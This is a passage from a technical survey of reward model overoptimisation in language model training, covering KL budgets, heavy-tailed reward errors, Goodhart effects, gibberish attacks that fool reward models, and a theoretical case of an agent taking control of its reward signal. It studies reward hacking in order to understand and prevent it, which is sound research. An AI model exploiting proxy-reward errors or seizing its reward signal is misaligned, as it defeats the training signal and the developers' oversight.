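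Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such methods also overoptimise, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same expression with different losses. IPO pushes the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' rewards towards a fixed margin, and SLiC stops pushing once the gap exceeds one. The researchers trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of the penalty coefficient for each. The share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-written ones in the dataset served as the true reward.

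With all three methods, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell, often before the first pass through the data was complete. With a weak penalty, most runs performed best after 25% of that pass, then got worse while the KL kept growing. The same rise and fall appeared when Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against an estimate of KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

The smallest model reached much higher KL than the others under the same settings and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. These results are probably consistent with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because in these methods the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

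The reinforcement learning curve d(α − β log d) fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The rise and fall appears across several methods, but the exact formula is less certain, and so is any estimate of the peak that depends on extrapolation.

Ordinary training statistics did not indicate where the peak was. For DPO and SLiC, the model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. For IPO the two were weakly related, but this came entirely from the difference between small and large models. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not remove the decline.

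Part of the problem, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is that many different policies can fit the same preference data equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference gives equally often. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with either. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each of them 1% of the time and the third answer 98% of the time. In a small simulated task with a single recorded preference, the three methods put substantial probability on sequences absent from the data.

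### How much distance the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how their constants depend on the number of comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K).

In their model, the possible answers have normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt, and whoever picks the M pairs to compare does not know the rewards in advance. They prove that no policy within the budget can gain more than

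σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the familiar σ√(2·KL) ceiling. The other part comes from the number of answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM normal draws. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset, a reference and a proxy whose gain comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit when both K and M are large. Noisy labels do not change the form of the result.

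Because of the logarithm, more data raises the possible improvement only slowly. If every answer suited every prompt, 600 comparisons could support a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 comparisons at most 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the KL budget K in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. They warn that raising it more slowly forgoes improvement, while raising it faster risks overoptimisation.

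Their experiments follow the gold reward design at a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of user conversations, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter chat model, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n.

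For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak rewards, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Peak reward therefore clearly does not grow in proportion to the data, or even to its square root. The √(log M) line still explained at least 94.7% of the variation when the proxy's size changed, when the reward-tilted policy replaced best-of-n, or when added noise flipped about a third of the labels.

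The square root itself has weaker support. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than a line in √(log M). The two are hard to tell apart because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 in the range tested, where √(log M) is nearly linear in log M. With noiseless labels, however, the square root fit the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

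The experiments also don't fully support the recommendation. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, not its position, so the rule that K should follow log M rests mainly on the theorem. They trained no policy by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n with 8,192 candidates reaches about 8 nats, and their version of the tilted policy only reweights the same 8,192 answers, so neither can produce an answer that the reference did not. Reinforcement learning can, and in the earlier experiments it used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. Setting K to log M would give a budget of about 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons, which may be much too small for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rule is a better guide to how the budget should change with more data than to how large it should be.

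### Does true reward have to fall?

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, true reward does not fall as the KL budget K grows. Their proof assumes that the proxy is the best estimate of each answer's reward given the data. Any policy's average true reward then equals its average proxy reward, so a larger budget cannot make the best policy worse. Once K passes a limit set by the data, more distance neither helps nor hurts. The decline seen in experiments must therefore come from a kind of proxy error that the theorem does not cover.

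*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler example. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n sampling under it never causes a systematic decline in true reward, however large n becomes. Aminian and colleagues likewise conclude that a larger KL is desirable when the proxy has no error, and that an intermediate strength of selection is best when it has some.

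*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rise and then a fall in true reward as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs, including best-of-n. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, their full account also covers conditions under which true reward improves steadily, declines from the start, or declines and then improves. Predicting the curve therefore requires knowing how the proxy's errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours, not just that the proxy is imperfect.

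### A model that predicts catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent whose reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer puts an enormous amount of information into the proxy.

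They define catastrophe by comparing two levels of performance. The first is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but benign. The second is what a capable agent achieves when it optimises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, which may lead it to rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic when it drops below a chosen threshold between the two. In a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace the first level with the value of deploying no agent. Falling below that value is harmful but not always catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. They therefore judge how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls towards a second level, the value of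 a course of events unrelated to what people want. By either definition, a chat model is not performing catastrophically if its gold reward is slightly below its reference's.

The main theorem puts a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/a) · KL(Bern(v)‖Bern(u)).

Here v is the safety threshold, u is roughly the value of optimising an unrelated reward, and Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v. The quantity a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

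Their simplest case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, one outcome in a thousand is safe, and only one in a million is attainable, but the designer does not know which ones are attainable. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For the agent to end up safe 90% of the time, the proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome first in about 90% of the groups. This takes about 8.5 bits of information per group, or 8.5 million bits in total.

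That is about a megabyte, which is feasible. The comparisons in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues provide at most 300,000 bits, one per label, but a company could collect more. The bound becomes unreachable only if safe outcomes are far rarer or any particular outcome is far harder to attain. Marklund and colleagues argue that both are true of realistic agents. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the whole future stream of requests, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

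This argument depends heavily on assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about another. But reward models do generalise. Those of Aouad and colleagues learned from 1,000 prompts and chose better answers to 128 others. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the problem remains if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work. If a few broad features separate safe outcomes from unsafe ones, a proxy could be safe with far less information than they estimate for the coding agent.

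Aouad and colleagues note that the two models share the same basic set-up. The models lead to different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when the data contain no useful information. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an answer that nobody has compared is on average as good as the reference's, so a blind choice does no harm on average. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an arbitrary attainable outcome is far worse than what an uninformed policy produces, so a capable agent with a poor proxy loses nearly everything. The first assumption seems closer to the truth for a chat model choosing among its reference's own answers, while the second is more plausible for an agent with wide powers over its surroundings, though neither paper tests it.

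Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, and show that however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and strength of optimisation will make the agent do better than those policies, provided that some of them are better than others in the true environment. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists but not how to find it. The reference in this theorem is also an agent that knows nothing, so staying close to it means giving up most of what a capable agent could do. A language model's reference policy is already very competent, and the theorem doesn't establish how far a policy can safely move from such a reference.

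## Which reward errors make distance dangerous?

Every proxy reward contains errors, but true reward can keep rising with distance under one flawed proxy and collapse under another. Two properties of the error account for most of the difference: how rare its extreme values are, and whether its size is related to the true reward. To study them, write the proxy reward of a response as

U = V + X,

where V is the true reward and X is the error. Both vary from one response to another, so each has a distribution under the reference policy.

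### Light and heavy tails

An error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls at least as fast as exp(−ax) for some positive a. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. Of those that exceed four standard deviations, fewer than 1% exceed five.

If a reward error is heavy-tailed, the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose this probability is 1/x³ for x above 1. One error in 1,000 is above 10, and one in eight of those is above 20. Likewise, one in eight of the errors above 1,000 is above 2,000. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

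A language model can write only finitely many responses of limited length, so its reward has a maximum and is never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

### Large proxy rewards at almost no distance

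Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kwa and colleagues prove an extreme version of it. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any level of proxy reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches that level within that budget.

The proof builds the policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses with a reward above t to c/t, multiplying all of them by the same factor. These responses alone then add at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

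(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)),

where P(U > t) is the probability that the reference exceeds the threshold. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail, the logarithm is proportional to t, the two factors cancel, and the cost stays near a fixed amount. For a normal tail, the cost grows with t.

Take a proxy reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, which averages 1.5 under the reference, and set c to 10.

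| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the true reward is light-tailed, it can move by at most σ√(2·KL), which is about 0.02σ in either direction at 0.0003 nats. The policy has multiplied its proxy reward by 11 but is no more useful than the reference. Reading its ordinary answers would not reveal this, because 99,999 in 100,000 come from the same distribution as before. The extreme scores would stand out in a training log, however.

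Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of reward to language models. They reweight whole responses by reward, then find the token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. This is always possible because each step only adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a fixed KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL will both grow, and true reward may grow with them. They worry more about a KL cap or target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits a reward error, and how extreme each exploit is. To make the exploits more extreme without exceeding the cap, it has to exploit the error less often or give worse ordinary answers. Once most of its reward comes from exploits,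 worse ordinary answers reduce that reward much less, so they expect quality to fall back towards the reference's. They did not test this argument in training.

The problem extends beyond KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider choosing only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the chosen responses returns to the reference's as the threshold rises. Thomas and Kwa explained why in an earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023). A very high sum most likely comes from both variables being fairly high if they are normal, but from an enormous value of the heavier-tailed one if they are heavy-tailed. Independently, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error determines whether strong optimisation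 is useless or harmful.

A reader of the post objected to the word "catastrophic", since a policy no better than its reference has only returned to where it started. The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine learning model loses an old skill while learning a new one. The objection is fair, because a policy like those in the table is useless rather than unsafe if the true reward is light-tailed in both directions. But if the true reward includes rare, enormous losses, a small KL divergence limits those losses no better than it limits enormous proxy rewards.

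### Independent errors waste distance

Distance is much less dangerous when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward V. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if V has no upper limit, the average true reward of the KL-penalised optimum rises without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero.

The exact solution to the penalised objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(U/β) and then normalises. Since the proxy reward U is the sum of the true reward V and the error X, this factor equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference, the second factor leaves the distribution of V exactly as it would be if the proxy had no error. This requires tails light enough for both factors to have finite averages under the reference, so the argument fails for heavy-tailed error.

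Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent standard normal variables and β is 0.25. Tilting by exp(4V) moves the mean of V from 0 to 4 and leaves its width unchanged, and tilting by exp(4X) does the same to X. True reward therefore rises by 4 and proxy reward by 8. Each shift adds 4²/2 = 8 nats of KL divergence, so the policy ends up 16 nats from its reference. Optimising V alone with the same β would also have raised true reward by 4, with a KL divergence of 8 nats.

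The error has doubled the distance without lowering the true reward. Under a KL budget of 8 nats, however, the noisy proxy raises true reward by only 2.8, whereas an exact one would raise it by 4. Larger errors add more distance. If the standard deviation of X is 3, the true reward still rises by 4 at β = 0.25, but the policy is now 80 nats away, and 72 of those nats come from optimizing for noise. A developer who saw only the 80 nats would probably stop the run.

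### Errors that depend on the true reward

Independence is a strong assumption, and small departures from it can change the result completely. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero for each value of V, but its variance depends on V. If it were independent of V, selecting for high U would raise V without limit.

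In the example as given, the average V of the selected responses stays bounded as the threshold rises. Only responses of middling quality have errors, and a high proxy reward is far more likely to come from a large error on a middling response than from an outstanding response. Kwa and colleagues state that this average tends to 0, but the limit is 1, because the middling responses with V nearest 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold.

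The proxy in this example is perfectly accurate for the best responses, yet it can be worse than one that is equally noisy everywhere. With independent error, true reward could rise because the proxy overrated excellent responses as often, and by as much, as mediocre ones. Thomas and Kwa conclude that this kind of success is fragile.

A formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows what matters in general. For any trait g of a response, the change in its average between the reference and the KL-penalised optimum is

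Cov(g, exp(U/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is under the reference and Z is the average of exp(U/β). Setting g equal to V gives the change in true reward. True reward falls exactly when the reference's responses with high values of exp(U/β) tend to have low V. With a large β, this is roughly the ordinary covariance between proxy and true reward. With a small β, the few responses with the highest proxy scores determine the result, so a proxy that correlates well with true reward on typical responses can still reduce it.

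If the true reward V and the error X are jointly normal, the true reward changes by (Var V + Cov(V, X))/β. It therefore falls when Cov(V, X) is below −Var V, which is possible only if the error varies more than the true reward. The table compares five kinds of error, with V standard normal and β = 0.25.

| Error X | Proxy reward gain | KL (nats) | True reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 4 |
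| Independent, standard deviation 1 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Independent, standard deviation 3 | 40 | 80 | 4 |
| Standard deviation 2, only when V is between −1 and 1 | 16.7 | 33 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation 3, correlation −0.5 with V | 28 | 56 | −2 |

The policy at 80 nats is as good as the one at 8 nats, but the one at 56 nats is worse than the reference. All of these reward errors are light-tailed, so the tail alone does not determine whether a distant policy is safe.

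Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the same question for responses selected above a threshold. With normal variables, they show that if the true reward varies more than the error, it rises without limit as the threshold rises, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected responses goes to zero. They call this the benign case. A developer who checked only the correlation among the highest-scoring responses would wrongly conclude that the proxy had failed.

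One example has a heavy-tailed error that depends on the true reward. The true reward is positive and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly when it is small. As the threshold rises, the average true reward falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. If the heavy-tailed error were independent of the true reward, the average would return to 1. In this example, a lighter tail makes the average fall faster, because a given large error then implies a smaller true reward.

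A reversal can happen even when the proxy's average error is small. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with one good output and many bad ones. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the proxy gives bad outputs a small positive reward. Suppose the reference produces bad outputs once in 1,000 tries and the proxy rewards them with 1. The proxy's mean squared error on the reference's outputs is then only 0.004. The optimised policy gives a bad output about three times in 1,000 at β = 1, and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, its KL divergence from the reference is only 6.4 nats, compared with 16 nats for the harmless policy in the example with independent error.

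### Diluted gains and reversed gains

Thomas and Kwa use two terms from Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart is the loss from selecting on a noisy measure, which partly selects for noise and so dilutes gains. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values so unusual that its normal relationship to the true reward no longer holds, which can reverse gains. Height helps in basketball, but the best players are usually not the tallest, which is an example of the regressional effect. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, illustrates the extremal effect because he needed leg braces to walk.

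Reward error that is independent of true reward can cause only regressional Goodhart. At worst, when the error is heavy-tailed, the gain in true reward disappears. True reward falls below the reference's only if high proxy scores go with low true reward. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge this and say that extremal Goodhart is probably the more important problem. They chose the independent case to show that optimisation can fail even there.

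Another reader of their post doubted that independence ever holds where it matters. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well, but the expert's verdict on a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation would no longer reflect its quality, and the error would be nothing like random noise. This objection seems right for any proxy that a policy can influence by persuasion, so the theorem about independent error describes a best case rather than a guarantee.

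### What kind of error do reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of two open reward models, a small one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They could not observe the errors, so they examined the scores, because light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 short texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution but were still consistent with light tails. They gave more weight to the Llama result because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens, and concluded that Starling was probably light-tailed in practice.

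Random samples rarely include extreme values, so the researchers also searched for 133-token inputs that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Keeping only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses would produce the same KL divergence, but would raise the average reward by almost five standard deviations if rewards were normally distributed.

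Later work has found far more extreme inputs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and passed its tokens through a fixed scrambled mapping, so that the reward model received gibberish. The reward model they attacked ranked first on a public benchmark. It gave the gibberish average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 under two different mappings, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens. Such scores are dangerous for a policy near its reference only if the reference has a reasonable chance of producing the text. A policy whose ordinary answers scored 17.5 would gain only about 0.26 by writing 43.8-point gibberish 1% of the time. If the gibberish were as improbable as the text from the earlier search, that would add 13 nats of KL divergence. The attack used no KL penalty. These results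 are evidence that reward models have very large errors far from normal text, but not that their errors are heavy-tailed under a normal reference.

Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why true reward falls in the gold reward experiments. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and true reward. A policy optimised for high error may produce features that the proxy rewards and people dislike. Length is a plausible example. A reward model that overrates long summaries will favour padding, and heavily padded summaries are worse, so the largest errors occur on poor responses. Kwa and colleagues also leave open the possibilities that better searches might find heavy tails in open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors. Dependence seems the most likely explanation because it doesn't require extreme scores, but they did not test it.

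Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy-tailed rewards by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these rewards and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its reference. They also tried penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL and whose higher orders penalise large probability ratios more. With these, the gold reward generally rose and levelled off. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence bounds the proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, whereas limiting KL does not.

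The comparison may overstate the benefit of the Rényi penalties. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, and Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient for both. Some of the added stability could therefore come from a stronger penalty that kept the policies closer to the reference.

Their transformation also shows that heavy tails can depend on the scale of the scores. Raising scores to a power keeps them in the same order, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same responses. The change affects only methods that respond to the size of a score, such as reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result. However, a bound can discard real information. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss.

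Heavy-tailed rewards are also less worrying when correct answers get the most extreme scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that best-of-n can keep improving under heavy-tailed rewards as long as the reward tail of correct responses dominates that of incorrect ones.

### A reference that allows too much

A policy can adopt bad behaviour with little KL divergence from its reference if that behaviour is much more likely under the reference than among the people the reference imitates, as with the silent teacher that Cohen and colleagues trained from Mixtral. Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable rule that could have produced the actions of trusted people, halving the weight for each extra bit in the rule's shortest program.

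The proof takes any rule that fits the data and constructs a variant that follows it until some event that has never happened before, then pursues nearly the highest possible proxy reward. Suppose the variant's program needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the search for a high-reward policy. The two rules make identical predictions until the event happens, so earlier data cannot distinguish them, and the imitator must give the variant at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. A policy that switches to pursuing reward after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

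This amount covers the rest of the agent's life. If the extra instructions took 100 bits, the total would be 69 nats, which a policy averaging 0.02 nats per token would accumulate in about 3,500 tokens. The trusted people might never behave this way, but the imitator still gives it some probability. This is dangerous when nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal.

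More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened needs a longer description, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No one can build the ideal imitator, and a language model only roughly approximates it. The experiment with the silent teacher supports part of the argument, but it did not test whether high-reward behaviour is generally simple to describe, which the theorem relies on. Cohen and colleagues argue that the ideal imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to be cautious about better predictors too. That is plausible, but we don't know how closely future language models will resemble the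 ideal imitator.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator, which Cohen had designed earlier with Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible rules for how the trusted people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those rules gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. These requests become rarer over time. With high probability, the set includes the rule that the trusted people follow. When it does, no action gets more probability than they would give it, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. A KL budget measured from the imitator therefore also limits how far the policy can move from the people. Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because they knew of no tractable way to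 build such an imitator.

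## Can a policy trained on a learned reward go far and stay good?

In several experiments, policies trained on a learned reward moved far from their reference and still performed well, provided that training kept them among outputs the reward model could score reliably or updated the reward model as they moved. The policies had at most 7 billion parameters, and other models evaluated their outputs. Theoretical guarantees cover only policies fairly close to the reference.

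### Coverage and distance

Coverage is how well the reward model's training data represent the outputs a policy produces. A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those in the training data, but the training data don't have to resemble the reference policy's answers.

Suppose a chat model's reward model is trained on comparisons between answers from several other models, and many of those answers set out the pros and cons in a table. The reference does this once in 5,000 answers, so a policy that always does it is 8.5 nats away, but the reward model has learned from thousands of tables. The reference also backs up flattery with invented statistics once in 20 answers, and none of the compared answers do this. A policy that always does it is only 3 nats away, but the reward model has learned nothing about how people would rate it.

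KL divergence and coverage can differ as measures of safety even when every compared answer comes from the reference. A set of 60,000 such answers would include about 12 of a kind that the reference gives once in 5,000 tries. It would probably include no examples of a disastrous response that the reference gives once in a million tries, yet a policy that gives that response 1% of the time is only 0.08 nats from the reference. Coverage therefore depends on the amount and source of the data as well as on the policy. A KL budget sets the same limit in every direction, but a reward model may be able to judge answers farther from the reference in some directions than in others.

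### Staying on supported tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, estimate that region one token at a time. A reward model is usually a language model whose next-token layer has been replaced with one that outputs a score, but Dai and colleagues keep both layers. Their network learns both to rank answers and to predict the next token of the answers in its training data, so it can estimate how likely any token is to come next in that data. They call a token supported if this probability is above one in 10,000. Adding the prediction task had almost no effect on how accurately the network ranked answers.

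The support estimate then changes PPO's value function, which predicts the reward that a partly written answer will eventually receive. PPO shifts the policy towards tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. When the policy writes an unsupported token, Dai and colleagues set the value function's target to −15, which is meant to be lower than any genuine value, so the policy learns to avoid the token. If the policy writes only supported tokens, the values are the same as in ordinary training. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages the policy from moving towards answers that the reward model scores accurately.

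An idealised version of the method provably improves the policy at every step until it has the highest proxy reward of any policy that uses only supported tokens. The guarantee is in terms of the proxy reward, so it does not protect against the reward model's errors on supported answers.

Errors are even more common on unsupported answers. Dai and colleagues collected the answers that a policy wrote during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. They checked how often the proxy and gold models preferred the same answer in each pair, using three runs with different random seeds.

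| Run | Agreement, supported answers | Agreement, unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement on supported answers was about as high as on held-out comparisons, and the share of unsupported answers grew during training. Part of the gap may have other causes, since a single unsupported token makes an answer unsupported and long answers have more chances to contain one.

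The main experiment used a gold model based on Llama3-8B, trained on 57,000 preference pairs, to relabel 30,000 examples. Proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters learned from the new labels, and the policy started as the chat model Alpaca-7B. The rival methods were plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, PPO with a ceiling on proxy reward, and two ways of combining four reward models. Most of them overoptimised, and as they did, the number of unsupported tokens per answer rose sharply. With the support rule, gold reward kept rising for all three proxies and finished highest.

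Dai and colleagues also plotted gold reward against KL divergence for their method and for KL penalties of several strengths. The penalised runs improved steadily only near the starting policy and then overoptimised, while the support rule avoided overoptimisation at larger distances. Their published algorithm also keeps a KL penalty, so this is evidence that the rule lets a policy move further from its start, but not that the penalty is unnecessary.

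The gold model is a synthetic judge, and its preferences are probably more consistent than people's. To get closer to human judgement, Dai and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge. It preferred plain PPO's answers to the initial model's 50.8% of the time after 79 training steps, but only 46.8% after 158. With the support rule, that rate rose from 57.5% to 61.5% over the same steps. The support rule also still did better when they flipped 15% of the proxy's training labels. But all these experiments except one used the same preference dataset, and the main results come from a single policy model. Dai and colleagues add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answers, a case they leave to future work.

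### What chi-squared divergence guarantees

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage with a single number. Write w for the ratio π(y|x)/π0(y|x), which is how much more likely the new policy makes a response. Their coverage coefficient is the average of this ratio over the new policy's outputs:

C = E_π[w].

C equals 1 for the reference itself. Suppose a policy gives only one kind of answer, which the reference gives once in 1,000 tries, and keeps the reference's proportions within that kind. Then C is 1,000, and only about one in 1,000 of the reference's labelled answers is relevant to the policy. In Huang and colleagues' convention, C is one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared penalty penalizes poor coverage.

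The link to reward error takes two steps. Let e be the proxy's error on a response, shifted so that it averages zero under the reference, and let s be its standard deviation there. The average error under the new policy is E_π0[(w − 1)e]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most s times the square root of E_π0[(w − 1)²], and that last average is C − 1. Therefore

true gain ≥ proxy gain − s√(C − 1).

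Huang and colleagues prove a version for errors on pairs of answers. The inequality needs only a finite s, so it holds for many of the heavy-tailed errors for which a KL penalty fails. The table gives both measures for policies from earlier sections and, for comparison, a mild improvement.

| Policy | KL (nats) | C |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed quality, shifted up by 0.4 standard deviations | 0.08 | 1.2 |
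| Disastrous response in 1% of outputs | 0.08 | 101 |
| Proxy reward above 1,000 in 1% of outputs | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Proxy reward above 1,000,000 in one output in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million |
| Always solves the hard mathematics problem | 6.9 | 1,000 |

C grows as the exploits of a heavy-tailed reward become more extreme, so a limit on C would rule them out. It would also rule out the policy that always solves the mathematics problem, so C is no better than KL divergence at telling good changes from bad ones. C measures how far one can trust the proxy reward to evaluate those changes.

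The two penalties also put different limits on the ratio w under the best policy. If R is the range of the reward, w for a response can reach about exp(R/β) under a KL penalty with coefficient β, but only about 1 + R/β under the chi-squared penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that has four possible answers and a dataset of n comparisons. The reference policy gives answer A half the time, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D otherwise. A is worth 0.5, D is worth 0, and one of B and C is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. About 14% of the time, the data contain neither B nor C. A reward model that favors B and one that favors C then fit the data equally well, and training may pick the wrong one.

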